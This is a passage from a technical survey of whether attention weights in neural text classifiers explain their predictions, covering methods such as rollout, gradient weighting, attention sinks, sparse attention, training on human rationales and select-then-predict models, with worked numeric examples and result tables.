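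In BERT, effective attention and ordinary attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as texts get longer. The large weights on separators in the middle layers disappear almost entirely under effective attention. Brunner and colleagues thus reach the same conclusion about separators as Kobayashi and colleagues, by a different method.

Effective attention can also mislead when used as a highlight. With the original weights in the example, the first word supplied 1.6 of the total of 2 and the third supplied 0.3, but effective attention ranks the third word highest. It can show that a large weight has no effect, but not which words supplied the sum.

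*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) argues that the proof covers only the weighted sum, while a head must also be able to compute the alternative weights from its queries and keys. If each query and key has 64 entries, the head can't produce every possible table of scores for a long text. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised much the same objection to Jain and Wallace's swapped weights.

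So there are fewer real alternatives than the proof by Brunner and colleagues suggests, but Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights still need not be unique. They propose enlarging the value vectors to the size of the word vectors, which have 512 entries in the original transformer, and adding the outputs of the heads instead of joining them end to end. For texts of up to 512 tokens, this makes the weights unique, so no other weights give exactly the same output. They found no loss of performance on ten text classification datasets. However, a unique weight can still multiply a very short vector.

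### Positions that no longer stand for one word

A highlight assigns the weight on position 4 to the fourth word. In the later layers of a transformer, the vector at position 4 also contains information from other words, as do the hidden states of a recurrent encoder. Researchers disagree about how much information from other words these vectors contain.

Brunner and colleagues trained a function to recover the original word from BERT's vector at each position and layer, choosing among the words in the same sentence. It mostly succeeded, though less well in later layers. They also estimated how much each input word contributed to each vector. The contribution of the word at that position shrinks in later layers but typically remains the largest of any single word.

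In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that connect words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up on the method when they tested its assumptions. By the middle layers, the vector at a position was no longer close in direction to the original word's vector. They infer that positions in later layers don't correspond to words at all.

The two results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. A layer can change the direction of a word's vector and still keep the information that identifies the word. Abdelhalim and colleagues compared the vectors directly, while Brunner and colleagues first learned a mapping between the two spaces, which can undo such a change. Also, being able to identify the word at a position doesn't rule out that its vector carries information about other words. The vector at "was" might be easy to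 identify as "was" and still contain the information about "dull" that decides the label.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the word vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured. That finding depends on how people read the maps, but it is a good reason not to take a sensible-looking pattern as proof that a head links particular words.

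### Tracing attention back to the input

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to correct for mixing by tracing the weights back through all the layers. Their simpler method is attention rollout, which Neely and colleagues included in their comparison of importance measures.

A transformer layer adds the output of its attention step to the vector already at that position, so part of each vector bypasses attention. Rollout represents this by averaging the layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. It then multiplies the results for all the layers:

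rollout = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

Each A is an average over the heads in its layer. In an invented example, a two-layer model reads "not good" and predicts the label from the vector at "good".

| Row of weights | On "not" | On "good" | On "not", after averaging with I | On "good", after averaging with I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at "not" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, at "good" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
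| Layer 2, at "good" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The last layer gives "not" a weight of only 0.1, but the vector at "good" already contains information about "not" from the first layer. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths, which gives "not" 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.425. The remaining 0.575 goes to "good".

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest amount that could flow back to each word. A path can carry no more than its smallest weight, so "not" gets 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and "good" gets 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. The two numbers add up to more than 1 because the method computes them separately. Flow is much slower than rollout, since its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square.

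They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They then replaced each word with a placeholder for unknown words and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and this measure over 2,000 sentences.

| Method | First layer | Third layer | Last layer |
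|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow improve greatly on the last layer's attention weights. However, the first layer's weights do almost as well without correction, perhaps because the vectors have not yet mixed there. The verb task is also unusually simple, because one noun decides the answer. With DistilBERT on film-review sentences, the correlation between the last layer's weights and gradient importance is 0.09, and rollout raises it only to 0.13.

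Rollout also helps to explain one of the model's mistakes on the verb task. In a sentence the model got wrong, rollout gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. When Abnar and Zuidema replaced that noun with a singular one, the model changed its answer, so it did depend on the noun.

Rollout still leaves out most of what a transformer computes. It ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so a large weight on a separator counts in full at every layer. It assumes that attention and the bypass contribute equally everywhere and all heads matter equally. It also omits the output layer and the feed-forward networks between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout computes, not for how the hidden states actually change.

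Rollout doesn't use the output layer, so it gives the same scores whichever label the model predicts. *AtMan* (2023) presents a method that manipulates attention inside the model and measures the effect on the output. The paper compares this method with a version of rollout adapted to a model that generates text. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, because Abnar and Zuidema designed it for encoders.

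### The missing sign

In one sentence that the verb model got right, the subject was "article", and the plural noun "systems" came just before the missing verb. Rollout gave high scores to both nouns, although only "article" was a reason to choose a singular verb. Rollout multiplies and adds positive weights, so its scores are always positive and cannot mark a word as evidence against the model's choice.

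Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this problem leads to a wrong highlight. They removed the item with the largest score in absolute value and checked whether the model's confidence in its predicted label moved in the direction implied by the score's sign. If the score is positive, the confidence should fall, and the explanation fails the test if it rises instead. They averaged the results over three ways of removing items.

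One correction is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient for the predicted label, as Serrano and Smith did for one of their rankings. In the worked example at the start, this gives "dull" a score of +1.62 for the predicted label, "negative". In a deeper model, the gradient also reflects every step between attention and the output.

The table shows the proportion of failures for raw attention and for three versions of the correction. Two of these versions keep only part of the gradient, either its size or its sign.

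| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

For questions about images, the item with the largest attention weight lowered the model's confidence in its answer 40% of the time, even though a reader would take that item as the main reason for the answer.

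Attention's inability to express a negative effect only partly explains its failures. The version that uses the size of the gradient can't produce a negative score either, but on AG News it reduces failures from 28% to 7%, presumably by selecting words that have a larger effect. The test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, however small, so a word with almost no influence can fail by chance. Attention therefore also does badly because it often selects a word with little effect in either direction.

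Weighting by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues propose, doesn't help here because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Liu and colleagues found that both this method and raw attention were among the worst on this test. Attention times gradient did best on simpler models but failed more often on transformers. Adding layers to the simpler models also increased failures for almost every method.

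Even a correct sign depends on what the sentence is compared with. In the three-sentence example from the erasure section, sentence A contributed +0.25 to the positive label, but removing it raised the sum because its weight went to the other sentences, one of which was much more positive. Sentence A therefore supports the label compared with a vector of zeros but weakens it compared with the rest of the text.

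### Gradients and relevance across layers

Attention times gradient covers one attention step, while rollout covers all the layers but ignores the label. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined the two. Their method, as Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) describe it in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, multiplies every attention weight by its gradient for the chosen label, sets negative gradients to zero and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does.

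This partly solves the problem of choosing heads, because a head with little effect on the label has small gradients and counts for little in the average. The method also produces different highlights for different labels. But setting negative gradients to zero removes evidence against a label from the highlight. In a restaurant review that mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage", a highlight for "negative" could no longer present the praise as a reason for the label, but it couldn't show that the praise counted against it.

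Cui and colleagues asked why researchers discard the negative values, and tried keeping them in a transformer that classifies images. This worked well for pictures of two animals, where the animal being explained got positive scores and the other got negative ones. The highlights were poor when there was only one animal. They suggest that the evidence for all 1,000 labels then comes from the same region, which leaves no clear place for the negative scores. They judged the highlights mainly by looking at the pictures.

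Multiplying signed scores across layers can also make evidence against a label look like evidence for it. Suppose a path from a word to the output passes through two attention weights, and increasing either one would lower the label's score. If the products of weight and gradient are −0.2 and −0.3, the path gets a score of +0.06. Each gradient already measures the effect on the final output, so multiplying them counts the direction of that effect twice. Discarding negative values avoids this error but hides all evidence against the label.

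An older approach, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the label's score and passes it back through the network. At each step, it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, so the parts add up to that score. In the worked example, it would divide −1.56 into 0.01 for "the", 0.05 for "film", 0.00 for "was" and −1.62 for "dull". An earlier method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiplies relevance scores of this kind by gradients.

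Relevance propagation is hard to apply to attention because attention multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the words. The division above treats the weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the vectors. But if "film" affects how much weight "dull" gets, then "film" deserves some credit for the −1.62. The model's output doesn't determine how much, so the propagation rule has to specify it.

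### Attention sinks

The problem is not limited to BERT's separators. Language models that generate text from left to right often put very large weights on the first token, even when it only marks the start. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

The usual explanation is that softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head can't give every position a weight near zero. A head may have nothing useful to retrieve for the current word, for instance because it specialises in a grammatical pattern that the sentence doesn't contain. It then puts most of the weight on a position where it does little harm. Clark and colleagues suggested this for BERT's separators in 2019. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the separators' vectors are short, which fits the explanation well because a large weight on a short vector adds almost nothing.

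The first token also has an advantage that does not depend on what the model has learned. In a left-to-right model, every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will therefore be biased towards early tokens in such models. Suppose each position in a three-word text divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier words. After two layers, rollout from the last word gives 0.32 to the first word, 0.24 to the second and 0.44 to the last. The first word scores higher than the second even though every position that can attend to both gives them equal attention. Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting for the number of positions that each position can attend to before applying either method.

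The effect can also appear later in the input. When *AtMan* adapted rollout to a model that takes both images and text, the scores concentrated on the last two patches of the image. The paper suggests that the restriction to earlier positions may have caused this too.

Dropping the sink from a highlight and rescaling the remaining weights can exaggerate a head's influence. Suppose a head puts 0.90 on the start marker, 0.06 on "dull" and 0.04 on "film". Without the marker, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and a head that had little effect now seems to draw heavily on the review. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector avoids this. If the marker's vector has a length of 0.05 and the other two have a length of 2, the contributions are 0.045, 0.12 and 0.08. The marker no longer dominates, and the small total shows that the head had little effect.

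Another option is to change the model so that it doesn't need a sink. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest designing an attention step that can collect almost no information when there is nothing to collect. One simple way is to add 1 to the denominator of softmax:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (1 + Σₛ exp(eₛ))

If four words all have a score of −4, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. The modified version gives each about 0.017, or 0.07 in total, so the head contributes very little. Because the weights no longer add up to 1, their total indicates how active the head is, which is useful for highlighting. Rescaling the weights to fill the colour range would lose that information.

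### Learning how to combine heads

The methods so far combine heads and layers by a fixed rule. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small network, ExpNet, to combine attention weights. For each token, ExpNet receives two weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, the weight that the classification marker puts on the token and the weight that the token puts on the marker. From these, it predicts whether a person would highlight the token as a reason for the label.

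ExpNet learned from human rationales for hate speech and from rationales written by a language model for film-review sentiment and grammatical errors. Mihaila trained it on two of these tasks at a time and tested it on the third, always against words that people had marked. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
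| Attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Attention and gradients (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

On grammar, randomly chosen words scored better than all twelve established methods that Mihaila tested, including LIME and integrated gradients. This is probably at least partly because each of those methods had to mark 15 tokens in every sentence, which leaves little room for a better ranking to improve the score. ExpNet could vary the number it marked. On a measure that needs no cut-off, ExpNet ranked first only on sentiment, and some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

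These scores measure plausibility, since ExpNet learns to predict what people mark. One of Mihaila's own results shows how far plausibility can be from faithfulness. On hate speech, a version using only the weights from each token to the marker scored 0.503, better than the full ExpNet and better than the weights from the marker to each token (0.484). But BERT predicts the label from the marker's final vector alone. In the last layer, the weights from a token to the marker affect only that token's own final vector, which the classifier never uses, so the weights that best predicted the human marks cannot have influenced the prediction.

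Mihaila argues that agreement with people is a more principled standard for high-stakes uses, because tests that remove words have serious flaws. Those flaws are real, but ExpNet's highlight shows a doctor or a judge which words a person would probably have marked, which would be reassuring even when BERT's prediction depended on something else. ExpNet can highlight any text, but it trains only on texts that BERT classified correctly, so it isn't trained to show which words led BERT to a wrong prediction.

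The targets cause this problem, so the criticism doesn't apply to the idea of learning a combination. A developer could train the same kind of network to predict how much the output changes when each word is removed. Its highlights would have the same problems as removal tests, but they would at least be about the model.

### Whether to use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova think attention is the wrong starting point for all this effort. In their view, people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most to the prediction, though they often don't say so. Input attribution methods, such as gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation, are designed to answer that question. Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason to prefer attention just because it provides one number per word.

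The corrections in this section support their case. Vector lengths account for the values that attention multiplies, rollout accounts for the earlier layers, and gradients account for the rest of the path to the output. A method that includes all of these is close to an input attribution method, with the attention weight as one factor among several.

One reply is that the alternatives have gaps too. Kobayashi and colleagues point out a flaw in plain gradients. If an output is the sum of terms k × a, the gradient with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. Ranking words by gradient therefore ignores how large their vectors are, as ranking them by attention weight does. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this, and integrated gradients do something similar. But integrated gradients also failed Liu and colleagues' test 23% of the time on one convolutional text model, compared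 with 4% on a model that answers questions about images.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each one needs, for example, a definition of what it means for a word to be absent, or a reference text to compare with. Comparing "dull" with an empty space will give it a different score than comparing it with "exciting", and neither comparison is the correct one.

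The survey cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey also cites a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, and experiments in which researchers altered an attribution map in almost any way they chose while barely changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace's main complaint against attention therefore also applies to some other attribution methods.

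None of this makes raw attention weights a better answer to Bastings and Filippova's question. An attribution method with a stated reference measures something definite, such as how the output differs between this review and an empty one, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report these choices. Highlighted raw weights don't measure an effect on the output, so any claim about the output has to come from the person interpreting them.

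Attention weights are still useful for narrower questions about the model itself. A developer who wants to know which positions a particular head draws on can start with its weights, but should check the lengths of the vectors they multiply before trusting the largest ones. A clinician who wants to know whether a sentence in a discharge summary led to a diagnosis code needs a measure that includes the path to the output.

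## Training a model to produce better highlights

The corrections in the previous section change what the highlight shows without changing the model. A developer who can retrain the model can instead change the training so that the attention weights themselves make a better highlight. The new weights may be more plausible, more faithful or both, but they explain only the retrained model.

### Sparse attention

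Softmax gives every word some weight, so even "the" gets a little colour. Sparsemax, the alternative that Neely and Schouten tested, can set weights to exactly zero. Its weights are the non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that have the smallest sum of squared differences from the scores. It computes them by subtracting the same number from every score and replacing negative results with zero. The number subtracted is the one that makes the resulting weights add up to 1. The table uses invented scores and subtracts 0.7.

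| Word | Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| film | 1 | 0.31 | 0.3 |
| was | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| dull | 1.4 | 0.46 | 0.7 |

The sparse highlight is easier to read, but it can wrongly suggest that the model ignored "the" and "was". If the encoder mixes words, "was" can still affect the output through the hidden state at "dull".

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how many words each hidden state depends on. They computed how strongly the length of a hidden state responds to a small change in each word's vector. They then measured the spread of these responses as an entropy, which is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. In recurrent networks trained on IMDB, the average entropy was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. On SST, it was 0.93 and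 0.91. The average changed more in a transformer trained on SST, falling from 0.73 to 0.63 with sparsemax, but a single non-zero weight still fell on a hidden state that depended on many words.

They also suggest that sparsity may make attention less faithful. On IMDB, they used an adjustable version of sparsemax and found that the weights correlated less with gradient and leave-one-out importance as they became sparser. Part of that decline may come from the statistic they used, a version of Kendall's τ. If only 10 of the 179 words in a review have non-zero weights, the other 169 tie at zero. This version of τ then can't exceed about 0.33 when the importance ranking has no ties, even if attention ranks the ten words perfectly. Neely and Schouten avoided this problem by comparing only the top words.

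Meister and colleagues also say that sparser attention spreads influence over more of the input words. Their evidence is correlations between −0.41 and −0.94, but these relate the entropy of that influence to a parameter that increases sparsity, so at face value they mean that sparser attention concentrates influence on fewer words. The paper's more modest conclusion, that nobody has yet shown a good reason to think sparsity helps, is easier to defend than the claim that it hurts.

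Sparsity may be more useful for tracing how a model works than for highlighting words. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing language models with a gate on every connection between two positions. A closed gate replaces the connection's softmax weight with zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while requiring the model to predict text almost as well as before. A 7-billion-parameter model kept only 0.44% of its connections, and its prediction loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

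The gates act after softmax, so the remaining weights don't have to add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to retrieve can close all its gates, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for at least 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. This is better evidence than a tidy heat map because it comes from replacing the components' activations and measuring the effect. However, the result describes the model's parts, so a reader who wants to know which words in a review led to the label would still have to trace the words' influence through those parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists as the method's limitation that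 it requires fine-tuning a trained model.

### Training attention on human rationales

Supervised attention uses human rationales as a second training target. Besides predicting the label, the model has to put its attention weights on the words that people marked. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a recurrent network this way to judge how one party in a sentence regards or affects another. Their loss is

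classification loss + λ Σₜ Aₜ ln(Aₜ/αₜ)

Here αₜ is the model's attention weight on word t, and Aₜ is the human target, which divides a total of 1 equally among the marked words and gives the others 0. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets how much it counts.

One example sentence is "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive." The question is how socialized medicine affects Medicare, and the rationale is the word "hurt". With one marked word, the penalty is −ln of that word's weight, which is 1.61 for a weight of 0.2 and 0.22 for a weight of 0.8. The untrained network put its attention on "Medicare", and the trained one on "hurt".

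The extra target also improved the predictions. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of sentences that express opinions, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, whose sentences describe things that are good or bad for someone. About 100 rationales were enough for a gain of 2.5 points.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people to judge the resulting highlights. They trained two convolutional networks on 1,800 film reviews. Both networks represent a review as a weighted sum of its sentence vectors. One learns its weights in the usual way, and the other weights each sentence by the predicted probability that a person would mark it as a reason for the label. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each with three highlighted sentences, and chose the copy whose sentences better supported the label.

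| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised and ordinary attention | 43.5% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary attention and random sentences | 57.2% | 15.7% | 27.1% |

Supervision clearly made the highlights more convincing. Ordinary attention often highlighted sentences about the plot, whereas supervised attention highlighted opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.0%, but that is a difference of only three reviews in a test set of 200, and the researchers had picked the best of several training runs.

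The workers saw only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When Strout and colleagues looked at reviews that both had misclassified, supervised attention tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. They consider the sample too small to draw a conclusion. If the pattern holds, supervision would weaken the safeguard that Pawar and colleagues hoped to give lawyers, because wrong predictions would come with reasons that look sensible.

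Researchers still use the approach with transformers. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a BERT classifier trained with a squared-error penalty to bring the classification marker's attention close to the words that annotators marked. The paper calls the resulting explanations both plausible and faithful, but the penalty measures only agreement with the annotators. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier results from learning with rationales as mixed, and cites a study in which rationales did not reliably improve classification of texts from a different domain.

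### Convincing highlights that miss the influential word

Zhong and colleagues tested plausibility and faithfulness separately, and their results on MPQA are the clearest example of the two diverging. Raters found trained attention a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for untrained attention. In direct comparisons, they preferred trained attention in 34.7% of cases and untrained attention in 18.0%.

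To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced each word in turn with a placeholder. The most influential word was the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then went through the words from highest to lowest attention weight until they reached the most influential one. The table shows how many words they had to check and how much attention weight lay on the words ranked above the influential one. The GFBF figures are for correct predictions.

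| Dataset | Attention | Words checked | Weight on higher-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFBF | Untrained | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| GFBF | Trained | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| MPQA | Trained | 16.98 | 0.69 |

On GFBF, training on rationales made the highlights more plausible and much more faithful. But on MPQA, the trained attention did worse than checking words in random order, which would use up only about half the weight.

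That baseline is somewhat too strict for a concentrated highlight. Suppose four words have weights of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and each is equally likely to be the influential one. The words ranked above the influential one hold 0.67 of the weight on average, even though attention and influence are unrelated. A value of 0.69 therefore shows that the dark words didn't help identify the influential one, but not that the model systematically gave it low weight. The comparison is also with chance, not untrained attention, so it doesn't show that supervision made the MPQA highlights less faithful.

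Zhong and colleagues suspect that rationale length explains the difference between the datasets. Rationales average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA. In one MPQA sentence, annotators marked "dissatisfaction over", and the model may not need "over". But the loss is lowest when each word gets half the weight. A model that gives "dissatisfaction" 0.9 and "over" 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.51, even if those weights accurately reflect what it uses.

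The loss also doesn't constrain the hidden states, so a recurrent network can satisfy it by attending to the marked words while their hidden states carry information from elsewhere in the sentence. Similarly, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models could keep their predictions while attending to other words. Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can even train attention to mislead readers about what a model uses.

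### Human marks, rules of thumb and a sparsity penalty

Human rationales are expensive to collect, so a cheaper training signal would be useful if it worked well enough. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compared three signals on recurrent networks.

| Method | What the added term rewards | Use of human marks |
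|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Low entropy, meaning weight on few words | None |
| Semi-supervision | Similarity to a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives | Word frequencies only, and none for entailment |
| Supervision | Overlap with the words that annotators marked | Full rationales |

The study measured only plausibility, meaning how well the weights matched human rationales, for entailment, hate speech and restaurant reviews. Supervision and regularisation improved the match on all three datasets, at least with a small λ. Semi-supervision helped on entailment and restaurant reviews but did little for hate speech, where the same word can be hateful or harmless depending on the post.

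Each method can fail in a different way. When the sparsity penalty is too strong, the weights concentrate on too few words. In one entailment example, the network attended only to "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other, and at that setting its F1 score on the dataset had dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793. Semi-supervision can't do much better than its rule, and on restaurant reviews the match settled at the rule's level. Supervision lowered the F1 score on entailment. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences shared, although a classifier may need them.

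The number of encoder layers mattered more than the choice of method. With three or five recurrent layers instead of one, all three methods were worse at producing highlights that matched the human marks. After early tests on models like BERT, the researchers also had little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible weights. This again suggests that the encoder's mixing of words is the main obstacle, and that an extra penalty on the attention weights does nothing to remove it.

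### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, changed the hidden states instead. A classifier only has to output the right label, so nothing in its training requires the hidden state at "film" to keep any information about "film". They added such a requirement in several ways. The simplest is to append the word's own vector to its hidden state or add the two together. Another, which they call tying, adds a penalty on the distance between the two vectors:

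(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − xₜ‖²

Here xₜ is the vector of word t, hₜ is its hidden state, T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Jukić and colleagues later used this kind of penalty in their study of agreement between methods. The last option is to hide some words and train the network to predict them from their context.

The table shows F1 scores for networks with additive attention, with the change after shuffling the attention weights in brackets.

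| Dataset | Standard | Word vector appended | Tying | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Tying lowers F1 by about a point and makes the prediction depend much more on where the weights fall. Appending the word's vector changes little on these datasets, presumably because the output layer can still use the mixed part of the hidden state. Training networks to guess hidden words works less reliably. With dot-product attention, shuffling the weights hurt these networks slightly less than the standard ones on both IMDB and SST.

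Tutek and Šnajder also found why shuffling does so little harm to a standard network. They calculated what the network would predict if one hidden state had all the weight. In the standard network, most positions in a sentence give nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence. On AG News, the average probability per position was 0.89, and tying lowered it to 0.62, much closer to 0.5, which favors neither class. This fits the idea that the hidden state at "was" in Jain and Wallace's "waste" review already contained the review's verdict.

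The weights matter more to the output after tying. The experiments don't directly show that the words with the largest weights are the influential ones, because they shuffle weights and don't remove words. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful highlight as one that favours words a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility. They describe their methods as far from foolproof, and the effect of tying often shrinks in deeper networks. On IMDB, shuffling lowers the tied network's score by 21.3 points with three recurrent layers, compared with 43.3 in a shallower network, although the standard network with three layers loses only 1.4.

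### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, keep the hidden states as they are but multiply each one by an additional number in the weighted sum. The sum becomes Σₜ αₜsₜhₜ, where a given word has the same sₜ in every text. They call this task-scaling because training sets each word's number to suit the task.

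The simplest version learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's vector by that number, and adds up the resulting entries to get sₜ. A second version learns a separate number for each entry of the vector, and a third passes the scaled vector through a small convolutional network. The simplest version did about as well as the others or better on most tests.

They evaluated it by deleting words from the text, using five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. The table compares networks with and without the simplest version of it. "Top word" is how often removing the highest-ranked word changed the label (higher is better), and "share removed" is the fraction of the text they had to delete before the label changed (lower is better).

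| Ranking | Attention type | Top word, without | Top word, with | Share removed, without | Share removed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Additive | 8.4% | 7.3% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Attention | Dot-product | 5.4% | 4.3% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention × gradient | Additive | 11.7% | 14.0% | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Attention × gradient | Dot-product | 8.2% | 11.8% | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The large gains appear only when the ranking uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights. Ranking by that gradient alone brought similar gains: the share removed fell from 0.36 to 0.21 for additive attention and from 0.42 to 0.22 for dot-product attention. When the highlight shows plain attention weights, task-scaling makes the top word slightly less influential than before. The formula suggests that the results differ because plain attention weights leave out the word scores, whereas the gradient with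 respect to each attention weight includes them. If "film" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a word score of 0.2, and "dull" has 0.3 and 2, the model multiplies their hidden states by 0.1 and 0.6, but a plain highlight still makes "film" darker.

When words are ranked by attention times gradient, the improvement from task-scaling is largest for long texts. In discharge summaries, the label changed after about 44 words were removed, compared with 220 without task-scaling. But these figures come from two different networks, and the one with task-scaling may be more sensitive to missing words. Removing the same number of random words from each network's input would show how much of the gain comes from a better ranking.

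### Predicting from the selected words alone

A more drastic remedy is to stop the model from using any word outside the highlight. In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a predictor sees only those words and outputs the label.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two parts together on beer reviews, using star ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell but no human rationales. Their training cost is

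(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is any point where the selection starts or stops. Selecting six consecutive words in the middle of a review requires two switches, while selecting six scattered words requires twelve. Training penalizes switches, so the selector learns to pick short phrases. For a beer's appearance rating, it might pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

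Lei and colleagues tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that highlighted about as many words. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. This comparison measures plausibility, while the case for faithfulness depends on the model's design.

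Training the two parts together is difficult because a word is either in or out, so ordinary gradients can't pass through the selection. Lei and colleagues sampled selections at random and averaged the results, which makes training unstable. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simpler method called FRESH. The paper brought together both sides of the 2019 dispute, since its other two authors are Pinter and Wallace. FRESH has three steps:

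1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and score every word, for instance by its attention weight or gradient.
2. Keep the words with the highest scores, or the consecutive stretch with the highest total. The experiments kept between 10% and 30% of the text, depending on the dataset.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the selected words.

The scores in step 1 don't need to be faithful. Even if attention picks words that the first classifier hardly used, the second classifier has to base its prediction on them. Jain and colleagues therefore call the selected text a faithful explanation by construction, and this holds however complicated the second classifier is. They also report that this method predicts better than models whose two parts are trained together.

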